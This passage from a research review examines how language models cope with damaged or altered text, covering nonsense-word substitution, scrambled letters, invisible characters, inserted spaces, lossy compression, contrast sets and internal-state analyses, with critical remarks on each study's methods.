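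The ability also depended on the kind of model. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, could not do the task at all. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions did it badly unless they could reason at length before answering. Gemini 3 Pro did best and GPT-5.1 came second, but Lupyan and Yang could not test Gemini 3 Pro in full because their access was limited. These models date from late 2025, so stronger ones may now recover more.

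Most people understand little of such passages, but they can learn something from them. Lupyan and Yang describe an earlier experiment in which adults read a children's story of about 600 words with "stronk" in place of "cricket". Afterwards, 38 percent chose "an insect" from a list of possible meanings for "stronk", compared with none of the people who had not read the story.

### Had the model seen the text before?

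The model recovered only one passage almost word for word, an excerpt from Charles Dickens's novel *Great Expectations*, which scored 0.99. The translation gave the narrator's family name as Pirrip and his first name as Philip where the altered text had "Strizz" and "Phelve", so the names must have come from memory. As Lupyan and Yang point out, the model still had to recognise the novel from its grammar, function words and punctuation. Of the five further changes, only the BLANK version allowed this near-perfect recovery.

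The model did poorly on many texts it had certainly seen, so memory was not sufficient. To test whether memory was necessary, Lupyan and Yang compared nine texts from the training data with matching student essays the model had not seen. The seen texts averaged 0.69 and the unseen essays 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Nine pairs are too few to rule out an advantage for seen texts. Suppose that the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 0.2. That is a cautious assumption, because in one pair the unseen text scored 0.38 higher than the seen one. The 95 percent confidence interval would then be

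0.08 ± 2.31 × 0.2/√9 = 0.08 ± 0.15

or from −0.07 to 0.23. The result is therefore compatible with no advantage at all, and also with one larger than the 0.16 by which the main test beat its floor.

The unseen essays contained new wording but not necessarily new facts, because the comparison required each one to share its topic with a text from the training data. For example, the sentence about a man moving into an apartment with his spouse came from a student's essay on a film. The altered text replaced his name, Chow Mo-wan, with "Wourge Phrear-gwurr", yet GPT-5.1 produced the surname Chow. The hyphen may have suggested a Chinese name, but nothing in the text pointed to that surname, so the model had probably recognised the film's plot.

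The model had never seen the essay, so simple recall of it cannot explain this result. But the result does not show that a model can recover facts it has never seen. A better test would use accounts of invented or private events and count the names and facts the translation got right.

### Scrambled letters, typing errors and invisible characters

Another way to damage a text is to keep every word and alter its letters. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, did this to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from 2021. They used three methods:

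- Shuffling put all the letters of a word in random order.
- Typing errors deleted one letter of a word, replaced another, swapped two neighbours and inserted a random letter, so that each affected word had four errors.
- Invisible characters, which a person reading the screen would not notice, followed every visible character, including the spaces.

One shuffled problem began "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi nad hfla atht uhmc ethiw refib", which unscrambles to "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber". The first two methods left numerals and words of one or two letters unchanged. The table gives accuracy when every eligible word was damaged. The Qwen3 models answered without an extended reasoning stage.

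| Model | Unaltered | Letters shuffled | Typing errors | One invisible character | Three invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 90.4% | 16.0% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.6% | 11.9% | 82.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 94.8% | 71.6% | 3.3% | 66.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 94.1% | 40.7% | 1.1% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 35.8% | 6.9% | 10.0% | 1.1% |
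| Qwen3 0.6B | 59.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The larger models handled shuffled letters far better than typing errors. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a shuffled word still has all its letters, whereas typing errors remove some and add false ones. They also suggest that the way these models encode position lets them treat nearby letters as a group, but they did not test this.

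Some words become identical when a reader ignores the order of their inner letters. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) gives the example of "form" and "from". Even so, scrambling lowered the performance of BERT, a 2018 language model, by less than Sperduti and Moreo expected. The surrounding words often show which word is meant. For example, "a letter from home" makes sense, but "a letter form home" does not.

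Zhuo and colleagues tested the effect of context by putting background text before each problem. This text fitted the problem but contained nothing useful for solving it. With typing errors in 30 percent of the words, the added text raised Qwen3 30B's accuracy from 48.2 percent to between 58 and 61 percent. With errors in 70 percent of the words, accuracy rose from 12.2 percent to between 21 and 23 percent. But with every word shuffled, the added text lowered accuracy from 40.7 to about 1 percent, although the paper's text describes the model as robust to longer shuffled inputs. The results table also contains at least one apparent misprint, so these figures need checking.

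Invisible characters left the text perfectly readable for people but nearly useless to some models. Varying the characters made them more harmful. Qwen3 30B solved 67.1 percent of the problems when the inserted characters were all the same, but only about 2 percent when the program chose among 256 kinds.

Zhuo and colleagues also split undamaged text into unusual tokens to test whether tokenization caused the drop in accuracy. With one token per letter, Qwen3 30B's accuracy fell only from 94.1 to 91.4 percent, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 93.6 to 88.3 percent. Splitting each word at a random point lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point for both models. Unfamiliar tokens alone therefore explain little of the accuracy loss in the table. Wrong or missing letters, and noise that the model has to ignore, matter more.

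GSM8K is an old and popular benchmark, so models may remember some of its problems. The shuffling and typing errors also left the numerals intact, so a model could guess a suitable calculation from a few recognisable words. These scores show how well models solve damaged school problems, but they are weaker evidence of how much of each text the models recovered.

### Correct answers without a correct restoration

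Models often wrote out a clean version of a damaged problem before solving it. Zhuo and colleagues examined this in Qwen3 30B on problems with one invisible character after each visible one, and used the same model to sort the responses.

| What the response contained | Share of responses | Correct answers within the group |
|---|---|---|
| A correct clean version | 22.4% | 93% |
| A clean version with errors or omissions | 44.9% | 28% |
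| No clean version | 32.7% | 33% |

About 44 percent of all responses had the right answer, but slightly more than half of these lacked a correct clean version of the problem. Some of the faulty versions probably kept the numbers and the question but got the setting wrong. A tester who judged recovery by answers alone would have concluded that the model read about twice as many problems correctly as it restored.

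When problems contained invisible characters, telling the model to clean up the text first raised its accuracy from 43.4 to 66.0 percent, and showing it an example raised accuracy to 78.8 percent. With 30 percent of the words shuffled, the model got 76.0 percent of problems right when told to rewrite the problem and 68.8 percent when told not to. With all words shuffled, accuracy was 34.5 percent with the first instruction and 35.0 percent with the second, both lower than with no instruction.

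### Spaces inside words

In *The Text Uncanny Valley* (May 2026), Tong, Xu and colleagues tested language models on text with spaces inserted inside words. This damage sometimes occurs when software extracts text from a PDF, turning "international" into "int er nation al". Accuracy was lowest at moderate rates of insertion and, unexpectedly, partly recovered when a space separated every letter from the next. The title refers to the theory that robots seem most unsettling when they look almost human.

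A word of k letters has k − 1 gaps between its letters. The program filled each gap with probability p, which took eleven values from 0 to 1. In the main task, a model received a long document and a copy with about 10 percent of its lines missing, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were legal contracts, proposed changes to computer code, and lists of 80 mathematics problems with solutions. The score fell when the model left out a missing line or listed one that was not missing.

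Three of the six model families showed the U-shaped curve: Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Grok 4.1 Fast mostly got worse as p rose, Qwen3-Plus gave irregular results, and DeepSeek-V3 often failed to produce valid output. On computer code, the three models with U-shaped curves improved slightly at first, probably because a few spaces broke up long names such as "getUserByEmailAndPassword".

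Extended reasoning did not remove the dip. GPT-5.2 did better with it at every level of damage, while Gemini 3.0 Flash mostly did not.

The recovery at p = 1 is surprising because that text gives the least information about where words begin and end. Spaces between letters look the same as spaces between words, as in "t h e c a t s a t". If lost information were the only problem, accuracy would be lowest there.

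Tong and colleagues propose that models read nearly normal text by comparing whole words, and fully separated text by working from letters. The tokens in nearly normal text are familiar words and parts of words, while almost every token in fully separated text is a single letter. Text between these extremes mixes intact words with irregular pieces, so neither method works well.

Adding two spaces, or a space and a tab, between words did not lower performance, so extra white space is harmless if the words stay whole. Putting three worked examples in the prompt did not help. Tong and colleagues conclude that the model's difficulty lies below the level of instructions, though they tried this only with Gemini 3.0 Flash on legal contracts.

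In another experiment, the program inserted a space only after the first letter of a word. The U shape largely disappeared for contracts and mathematics, and scores on computer code rose steadily. Tong and colleagues infer that irregularity, not the amount of damage, causes the dip. But this version also does much less damage. A seven-letter word has six gaps, so filling only the first gives a rate of 1/6 even when the program alters every word. A fairer comparison would insert the same number of spaces in both versions, for example after every second letter in one and at random in the other.

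They also measured how varied the tokens were, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the share of a document's tokens that are token t. A document that used 1,024 different tokens equally often would have an entropy of 10 bits, and one that used 26 letters equally often would have 4.7. Entropy rose and then fell as the program inserted more spaces, as the two-method theory predicts. However, it peaked at a lower rate than the one at which the models did worst, whereas Tong and colleagues had expected the two to be close together. They also calculated it with a tokenizer made for GPT-4, which Gemini and Claude do not use. The measurement is compatible with their theory but does little to confirm it.

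The task may explain part of the dip, because the score required an exact match for each line. At p = 0 and p = 1 the spacing follows a simple rule, but at p = 0.5 a model has to copy an arbitrary pattern of spaces without a mistake. Tong and colleagues say that most of the drop came from failures to find the missing lines, not from formatting. A test on 500 single mathematics problems gives better evidence, because models had to produce only a number. Gemini 3.0 Flash again showed a clear U shape, but GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed near their normal scores.

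A second task, finding lines that someone had added to a document, gave little further support. Claude 4.5 Haiku's score on mathematics fell from about 0.95 to 0.75 and then recovered. The other curves were mostly flat or only slightly U-shaped.

Moderate fragmentation can be worse than complete fragmentation for some models, especially when they must compare long documents exactly. The warning about scanned documents is less certain, because Tong and colleagues did not measure how often extra spaces occur in real documents. At p = 0.5, a seven-letter word gets three extra spaces on average, which is probably far more than in an ordinary scan.

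### Deleting text and restoring it

In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, Zou, Tong and Li (2026) deleted part of a text and had a model rebuild the whole from what remained. They wanted to store text in less space, but the procedure also tests how well a model can reconstruct text. They took most of their texts from BBC News and mainly used Gemini 2.0 Flash to rebuild them, instructing it not to add new facts.

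The table shows results for one of their deletion rules, which sorts words into three groups by how common they are in English, then deletes words at random from each group. The rule keeps punctuation and numerals. The second column gives BERTScore, which measures similarity using embeddings. The third gives the share of names, dates and similar items from the original that reappeared. For the last column, Claude Opus 5 judged whether three to five listed facts per article had survived.

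| Share of text kept | BERTScore | Names and similar items recovered | Facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.98 | 94% | 93% |
| 70% | 0.96 | 85% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.93 | 72% | 56% |
| 30% | 0.89 | 54% | 34% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 27% | 12% |

BERTScore fell by only 0.13 while most of the facts disappeared. A reconstruction that reads like a news report on roughly the right subject can score above 0.8 whatever it claims. Deleting single characters at regular intervals made the mismatch between score and accuracy even clearer. With half of the characters gone, Gemini's reconstructions still scored above 0.80 but preserved only about 1 percent of the facts.

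Four people, including three of the study's authors, checked 54 reconstructions without knowing how much text the decoder had received. The reconstructions came from two deletion rules, one of them a variant of the rule in the table. With half the text kept, the annotators judged that about half of the facts had survived. With a tenth kept, they judged that 3 percent had survived, yet the average BERTScore was about 0.84.

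The kind of error also changed with the amount of text kept. With half the text kept, roughly a third of the facts were present but wrong. With a tenth kept, most were missing. Wrong facts are more dangerous than missing ones because a reader who has only the reconstruction can't tell which facts are wrong. One reconstruction changed "general election" to "general Kennedy", which is easy to spot, but a wrong name in a sensible sentence would not be.

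Complete invention was less common than distortion. The annotators confirmed it in 4 of the 54 texts, three of them from the versions that kept a tenth of the original. The decoder invented more under some other deletion rules. When those rules left only 5 percent of the text, the reconstructions were longer than the originals, and about three quarters of their names and similar items had no match in the source.

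Recovery depends on what the program deletes as well as how much. Another rule removes vowels and shortens words, so that "documentation" becomes "dcmnttn". With half of the text kept, this rule left only 13.5 percent of names and similar items intact, but Gemini's reconstructions contained 76.0 percent of them. The rule that deletes whole words left 61.6 percent intact, and the reconstructions contained 72.2 percent. Gemini restored 73.1 percent of the items damaged by shortening, but only 32.3 percent of those removed by whole-word deletion.

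A few consonants can be enough to identify a name, but a deleted name leaves no letters to work from. Gemini could still restore a deleted name if the name appeared elsewhere in the article or if the model's training data covered the story. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that using public texts may make reconstruction easier. They did not compare these articles with private texts on similar subjects, so we can't tell how many of the restored names came from training data.

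Training a model on a particular kind of damage also helps. Zou and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on pairs of damaged and original texts. With half of the text kept, its BERTScore rose from 0.90 to 0.96, slightly above Gemini's 0.95. But as the table shows, a reconstruction with a high BERTScore can still contain factual errors.

### What redundancy can restore

Language is redundant, so some parts of a text can be predicted from others. The word after "I would like to thank" is probably "you" or a name, and a reader loses little if it is missing. Zou and colleagues report that zlib, an ordinary compression program, shrank the news texts to 51 percent of their original size and could restore every character. Deleting half of each text saved about as much space but lost nearly half of the facts. The redundancy lies in patterns spread through the whole text, so deleting half of the words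 cannot remove it.

A small part of a text can be enough to identify its subject. Zou and colleagues gave the shortened articles, without any reconstruction, to simple programs that match words. With a tenth of each article kept, one program assigned 85 percent of the articles to the correct topic out of five. Another used a summary of each article to find the original among about 200, and was right 99 percent of the time. These programs do not use a language model, so a high score on such a task is weak evidence that a reader could recover what the article said.

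The same difference appears in the nonsense-word passages, where grammar and function words often revealed the kind of event but not which people or things were involved. When a text does not determine a detail, even a better model can only make a better guess or remember the answer.

Researchers have largely not tested how well models recover numbers. The standard nonsense-word passages, the shuffled mathematics problems and the news texts with deleted words all kept their numerals. Lupyan and Yang removed numerals in one version, but they removed capital letters at the same time, so either change could have caused the drop.

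## When the answer stays the same, what is the model relying on?

A correct answer to an altered text is evidence of reading only if the model had no other way to reach it. Suppose that a programming exercise gives a list of daily share prices and asks for the largest profit from buying on one day and selling on a later one. A tester deletes a third of the words, and the model still writes the right program. It could have done so in at least four ways:

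- It read the remaining words, which still describe the task.
- It recognised a well-known exercise and reproduced the usual solution.
- It used a clue that the tester left in place, such as the function name `max_profit`.
- It guessed, because exercises about share prices usually ask for the largest profit.

A meaning-changing control can separate reading from the rest. If the tester changes "largest" to "smallest", a model that reads the text should write a different program. A model that relies on recognition, an old clue or a guess will tend to write the old one. Other changes help to tell these apart:

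| Change | Reading | Recognition | Untouched clue | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a key word | New answer | Old answer | Old answer | Old answer |
| Hide the clue | Still right | Usually still right | Fails | Usually still right |
| Use a new exercise of a common kind | Right | Fails | Right | Often right |
| Use a new exercise with an unusual aim | Right | Fails | Right | Fails |

Real results are rarely this clear, because a model can combine several methods. A function name can also both describe the task and cue a known solution.

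### Contrast sets

Linguists have long compared "minimal pairs", such as "bat" and "pat", which differ in one sound and in meaning. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced the form of this method now common in language-model testing. An expert writes one or more slightly different versions of a test item, usually with a different correct answer. For example, changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reverses the order of two events in an astronaut's career. The original and its variants form a contrast set, and the model passes only if it answers every item in the set correctly.

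Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing benchmarks and tested strong models of the time. The table shows four of the benchmarks. The scores are percentages, except that the first two for DROP are F1 scores, which give partial credit.

| Task | Model | Original items | Edited items | Whole set correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
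| Is an argument for or against a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Counting and arithmetic from a passage (DROP) | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

The film reviews came in pairs with opposite labels. If both accuracies describe the same reviews, they imply that BERT gave both reviews in a pair the same label about 22 percent of the time and almost never got both wrong. So when BERT failed on a pair, it was nearly always because its label did not change when the review was edited.

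The edits had not simply made the items harder. When the researchers answered items their colleagues had written, they scored 94.3 percent on original film reviews and 93.9 percent on edited ones. The gap was larger for Quoref, a test of whom or what a passage refers to, where their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4 percent.

Contrast sets can show that a model misses a distinction, but a good score can't confirm that it understands the text, because a few edits never cover all the changes that matter. Gardner and colleagues also advise against choosing edits because a particular model fails on them, since the set would then reflect that model's weaknesses.

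The method needs a correct answer for each edited item so that the tester can check whether a response matches the new answer, the old answer or neither. Without the new answer, the tester can't tell whether a changed response reflects the item's new meaning or is an error caused by the edit.

### Fifty programming problems

In July 2025, Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested six models on 50 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. They first removed the worked examples and stated limits from each problem, then edited the description up to ten times in a row. There were three kinds of edit:

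- Deletion removed 10 percent of the tokens at each step.
- Jargon replaced an ordinary word with an obscure one, such as "characters" with "phonemes".
- Reversal replaced a key word, for example "max" with "min".

Each prompt contained either the original function name or the neutral name "solved". Ismailov and Asanova ran the models' 11,853 programs on the tests for the original problems. A pass counted as coping with the damage if the prompt had a deletion, but as ignoring the change if it had a reversal.

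| Edit | Passed the original tests, name visible | Passed the original tests, name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Reversal | 46% | 34% |

With the function name visible, 54 percent of the programs written after reversals failed the original tests. Ismailov and Asanova describe these failures as the cases where the model responded to the new meaning. They conclude that models perform well when text is missing but often don't respond to changes that matter, and that the function name strongly biases them toward the original solution.

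### Did the models solve the new problems?

A program can fail the original tests because it solves the new problem instead, or because it solves neither problem, for example by crashing. The models had failed about 8 to 15 percent of the unedited problems, so reversals raised the failure rate by roughly 39 to 46 percentage points. The published scores do not separate the two kinds of failure.

Passing the original tests is also weak evidence that a model ignored the edit. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the words to replace, and nobody wrote new solutions to confirm that the correct program had changed. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that correct solutions to some edited problems may still pass the original tests.

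Some prompts were also contradictory or unclear. If the description specifies a minimum but the function name contains "max", a programmer would reasonably ask which is right. The jargon edits had a similar problem. One exercise was to count the segments in a string, where a segment was defined as an unbroken run of "non-space characters". The edit changed "characters" to "phonemes", which are units of speech. All six models still wrote a program that split the text at spaces, which may have been the most sensible reading of a badly worded request.

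After jargon edits, the reasoning versions of the models passed the original tests 4.0 points more often than the standard versions. After reversals, the difference was 1.6 points and not statistically significant. Ismailov and Asanova infer that reasoning does not make models more sensitive to changes. But a model that programs better also makes fewer accidental mistakes, which would raise its score on the original tests whenever an edit left the correct program unchanged.

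### How much text did the deletions remove?

The abstract gives the 85 percent result for prompts that had lost 90 percent of their text. According to the method section, however, each step deleted 10 percent of the *remaining* tokens. Ten steps would then leave

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or 35 percent of the text, not 10 percent. The introduction describes 85 percent as an average, apparently over all the steps, whereas the results section reports a median above 85 percent after the loss of 90 percent of the text. Under the stated procedure, the prompts in steps one to ten kept an average of 59 percent of their text.

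The results also include a collapse after at least 80 percent of the words were removed, but this procedure can't remove that many in ten steps. Either the description of the procedure or the reported amounts must be wrong. If each step had removed 10 percent of the *original* tokens, 10 percent would have remained after nine steps.

The deletions also left punctuation and code intact. Every prompt still included the function's inputs, and half included its descriptive name. A line such as `max_profit(prices)` reveals much of the task even if the description is badly damaged. The study ran the deletion test on only three of its six models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

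More narrowly, the results still show that with the code intact, these three models solved nearly as many problems after deletions as before, and that hiding the function name lowered their pass rate by 20 points. The name clearly helped, but the test can't show whether the models used it as a description of the task or as a reminder of a familiar solution. A tester could find out by writing new exercises with descriptive function names, then hiding those names. If the pass rate fell just as much, the models would have been using the names as descriptions.

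### Tests with new answers

In May 2025, Luo, Zhu and colleagues had already made a stronger test of this kind in *Success is in the Details*. They changed details in 186 programming problems, and experienced competition programmers wrote solutions to the new versions. Running those solutions on the original test inputs gave the correct outputs for the new versions.

One of their examples changes "add one" to "double one". Suppose the aim is to change one number in the list 2, 3, 4 to make the product as large as possible. Adding one to 2, 3 or 4 gives a product of 36, 32 or 30 respectively, but doubling any of them gives 48. A model that still looks for the best number to increase by one has missed the edit.

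Most models did worse on the new versions, often by more than 15 percent. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1 had smaller drops, which suggests that reasoning helps, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than on the originals. The most common error was to solve the original problem. This is better evidence that models overlook small changes of meaning than the 54 percent figure is. But some of the drop occurred because models sometimes noticed the change and mishandled an unusual condition.

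Tests with logic puzzles give similar results. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, whose answers differ from the originals. In one, a man's dog crosses a river without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The familiar answer is that the river is frozen, but this version takes place on a hot day, and the intended answer is that the dog is bald.

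The models had solved the original puzzles almost perfectly. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4 percent and GPT-4o 29.5 percent. The reasoning model o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. These models date from May 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Not every error came from recall, since a model could reject the remembered answer, a frozen river, and still fail to produce the correct one, a bald dog.

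*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) pairs a meaning-changing edit with a paraphrase. The test used school mathematics problems that a model could already solve without writing out any reasoning. These are the English results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1:

| Change | What the score counts | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
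|---|---|---|---|
| One number changed | Old answer repeated | 32% | 20% |
| Problem paraphrased | Correct answer | 81% | 99% |

The first row probably overstates memorisation, because about 10 percent of the number changes left the correct answer the same. The score also seems to count a match in any of ten attempts, which makes an accidental match more likely. A model that doesn't give the old answer may still get the new one wrong.

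### When the missing information is still there

Deleting a requirement has little effect if the prompt contains it elsewhere. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) includes an exercise in which the original instruction is to insert a number between every two neighbouring items in a list. The edited instruction is only to insert the number "into" the list, but the example below it still shows that the list 1, 2, 3 and the number 4 give 1, 4, 2, 4, 3. A model can work out the missing requirement from this example without remembering the exercise.

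Akli and colleagues removed requirements, made wording vaguer or added formatting errors in two sets of programming problems, and tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. In HumanEval, which has short descriptions, 40 programs went from wrong to right for every 100 that went from right to wrong. In LiveCodeBench, where the problems also have stated limits, input formats and several examples, 99 went from wrong to right for every 100 that went the other way. They attribute the difference mainly to the information repeated across these parts of a problem.

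The edits changed individual results in LiveCodeBench, even though the gains and losses cancelled out. In one problem about roads between cities, the model had wrongly used the length of the longest single road instead of the longest route. After the testers deleted the limit on road length from the problem, it wrote a correct program. Akli and colleagues think the limit had led it to a familiar but unsuitable solution. That one success could be chance, but they found 69 problems on which the edits consistently helped several models.

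### Familiarity without recall

A model can benefit from knowing a subject without repeating a stored answer. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues examined this in *MemoReason* (September 2026), using the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They wrote 12 questions about each and made ten fictitious versions of every article, with new names, dates and numbers. Rules kept events in the right order and ensured that totals still added up. This comparison is much larger and more closely matched than the nine pairs of seen and unseen texts in the nonsense-word study.

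All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions when a question required reasoning and its answer had changed. The drops ranged from 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8. Only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the wrong answers to these questions matched the answer from the real article, so a test that looked only for those matches would have missed almost the whole effect.

Tighidet and colleagues do not identify the cause. Invented names may be harder to keep track of, or knowledge of the real subject may help a model connect facts. For the three models they highlight, accuracy was lowest when the text mixed real and invented details. It partly recovered when everything was invented, perhaps because there were no real names left to conflict with the new facts.

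### Measuring changes inside a model

Researchers often can't tell from the answers alone which of these explanations is right, so some also examine a model's internal calculations. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Researchers can run the original and altered texts through the same model and compare the hidden states.

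One measure for this is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Put the hidden states for the original text in a table A, with a row for each token, and those for the altered text in a table B. After subtracting the average from each column,

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

where AᵀB combines the columns of the two tables, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The result is between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the tokens have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both tables, even if all the numbers in one are twice as large.

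CKA pairs hidden states by position, so it can give misleading results when an edit changes the number of tokens. Suppose each hidden state is a single number and four tokens have the values 0, 0, 1, 1. An edit adds a token with the value 1 at the start and changes nothing else. If the tester cuts the altered text to its first four tokens, the values are 1, 0, 0, 1, and CKA is 0 even though none of the original tokens' values changed.

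Hidden states can also differ without affecting the answer. Activation patching tests whether a difference matters. The researcher runs the altered text, replaces part of the model's internal state with the corresponding part from the original run, and lets the model continue. If O is a score for the output,

recovery = 100 × (O(patched) − O(altered)) / (O(original) − O(altered))

For example, if an error score is 4 for the original text, 6 for the altered text and 5.5 after patching, the recovery is 25 percent.

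### Synonyms, shuffling and random words in GPT-2

In *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues used both methods. They altered 300 Wikipedia texts and measured the effect on GPT-2, a 2019 model. The table shows results at a perturbation rate of 30 percent.

| Change | Difference in output | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 3.92 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |
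| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Typing errors | 0.80 | 7.19 |

The difference in output is the length-scaled Levenshtein distance between the texts GPT-2 generated from the original and altered inputs, so it measures wording, not meaning. Negative log-likelihood measures how improbable a text is under the model. The rise of 1.51 for synonyms means that the average probability of each token was about 4.5 times lower. For random tokens, it was about 105 times lower.

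Random tokens therefore disrupted the model's predictions far more than synonyms did. But the score appears to include the altered text, so inserting an unlikely token raises it even if the model predicts the rest well. The 30 percent rate also refers to different quantities in different rows. Shuffling affected one continuous stretch containing 30 percent of the tokens, while typing errors affected 30 percent of characters, so about 83 percent of five-letter words would contain an error.

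Shuffling left GPT-2's hidden states relatively similar to the originals, as measured by CKA, while typing errors and random characters changed them the most. The effect of synonyms can't be ranked reliably because they can change the number of tokens. Chan and colleagues cut the texts to equal length, but point out that this does not align corresponding words.

Chan and colleagues used patching only for random tokens and shuffling, which keep the token count the same. Each patch replaced the output of one of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Restoring heads that tend to copy tokens into the output usually helped more than restoring others. After allowing for each head's layer and strength, the correlation between copying and recovery was 0.73 for random tokens and 0.51 for shuffling. They caution that copying itself may not have caused the recovery.

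So the internal evidence is weakest for synonyms, the one change in the study that should roughly preserve meaning. Even these replacements may change the meaning, because they came from WordNet, which often supplies a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. A better test would compare the effects of replacing words with checked synonyms and with opposites, all with the same number of tokens as the original words. If both changed the hidden states by the same amount, the measure would be responding to wording more than to meaning.

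Chan and colleagues also compared four sizes of GPT-2 with two small Qwen2.5 models. At the 30 percent rate, synonyms raised negative log-likelihood by almost the same amount in both families. Shuffling raised it by 0.30 more in GPT-2 than in Qwen, and random tokens raised it by 0.86 more in Qwen. The families divide text into tokens differently, so these comparisons are approximate.

### Changed names and number formats

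Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, examined the internal workings of somewhat larger models. They altered 677 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, either by changing the characters' names or by changing how numbers were written, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". The table gives the share of problems that a model solved in the original version but not the altered one.

| Model | All problems | Names changed | Number format changed |
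|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

Han and colleagues call these flip rates but count only answers that change from right to wrong. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), a study of logic problems, counts changes in both directions and finds that many answers can change while accuracy hardly does. Han and colleagues do not report accuracy before or after the edits, so their figures can't show the net change in accuracy.

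Some of the rates are surprisingly high. Mistral must have solved at least 63.1 percent of the original problems in the number-format group to lose that many. If it had solved 70 percent, changes like "5 dollars" would have made about nine in ten of its correct answers wrong. In *Brittlebench*, by contrast, paraphrasing multiple-choice questions did not lower the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a similar model.

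The scoring may be partly responsible. Models had to put the final answer after a special marker, and a change in number format could have led them to write the answer in a form the scoring program rejected. Han and colleagues do not describe a check for this.

Han and colleagues then examined 60 flipped answers from each model. For the tokens that differed, they replaced the hidden states at each layer with those from the original run. This restored 43 of the 60 correct answers in Llama, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. They conclude that an edit's harmful effect passes through a narrow part of Llama but spreads widely through the other two models.

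Misaligned tokens could also explain the difference. If two prompts line up exactly, replacing every changed token's state before the first layer makes the altered run identical to the original, so it must restore the answer. Replacing the states just after that layer should usually have nearly the same effect. A result of 0 out of 60 therefore suggests that the replacements may have missed some changed tokens or put states in the wrong positions. New names and number formats can change the token count, and Han and colleagues do not explain how they handled this.

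They also converted the hidden states at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. When the final answer flipped, the predictions for the two versions began to differ about two layers earlier on average than when it stayed the same. This difference was statistically significant in all three models, but the layer where predictions diverged was a poor guide to whether a particular answer would flip, scoring between 0.54 and 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

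### How far small models can guide us

The largest models in Chan and colleagues' study have about 1.5 billion parameters, and those in *Fragile Reasoning* have 7 or 8 billion. Neither study examined the internal workings of a current leading model. The three models in *Fragile Reasoning* gave very different patching results despite their similar sizes, so we have little reason to assume that a much larger model would resemble any of them.

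Tests on small models may also overstate how often models miss edits. In Luo and colleagues' programming test, scores on the altered problems fell less for larger Qwen2.5-Coder models than for smaller ones. But size did not remove the effect of familiarity in *MemoReason*, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall accuracy and still did worse on fictitious articles.

Outside researchers can test closed models such as Claude with contrast sets, but they can't inspect the models' hidden states. With larger open models they can do both, and check whether the hidden states change more when a word is reversed than when it is replaced with a synonym of the same length.

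## How can several perturbations be combined in one test?

A model that handles synonyms well may still fail on shuffled or fragmentary text, because each change removes different clues. Researchers therefore often apply several perturbations to the same items. The results vary so much between perturbations and between tasks that a single average can mislead. Researchers learn more by reporting each perturbation separately, pairing it with an edit that changes the meaning, and testing some perturbations together.

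### Seventeen kinds of edit

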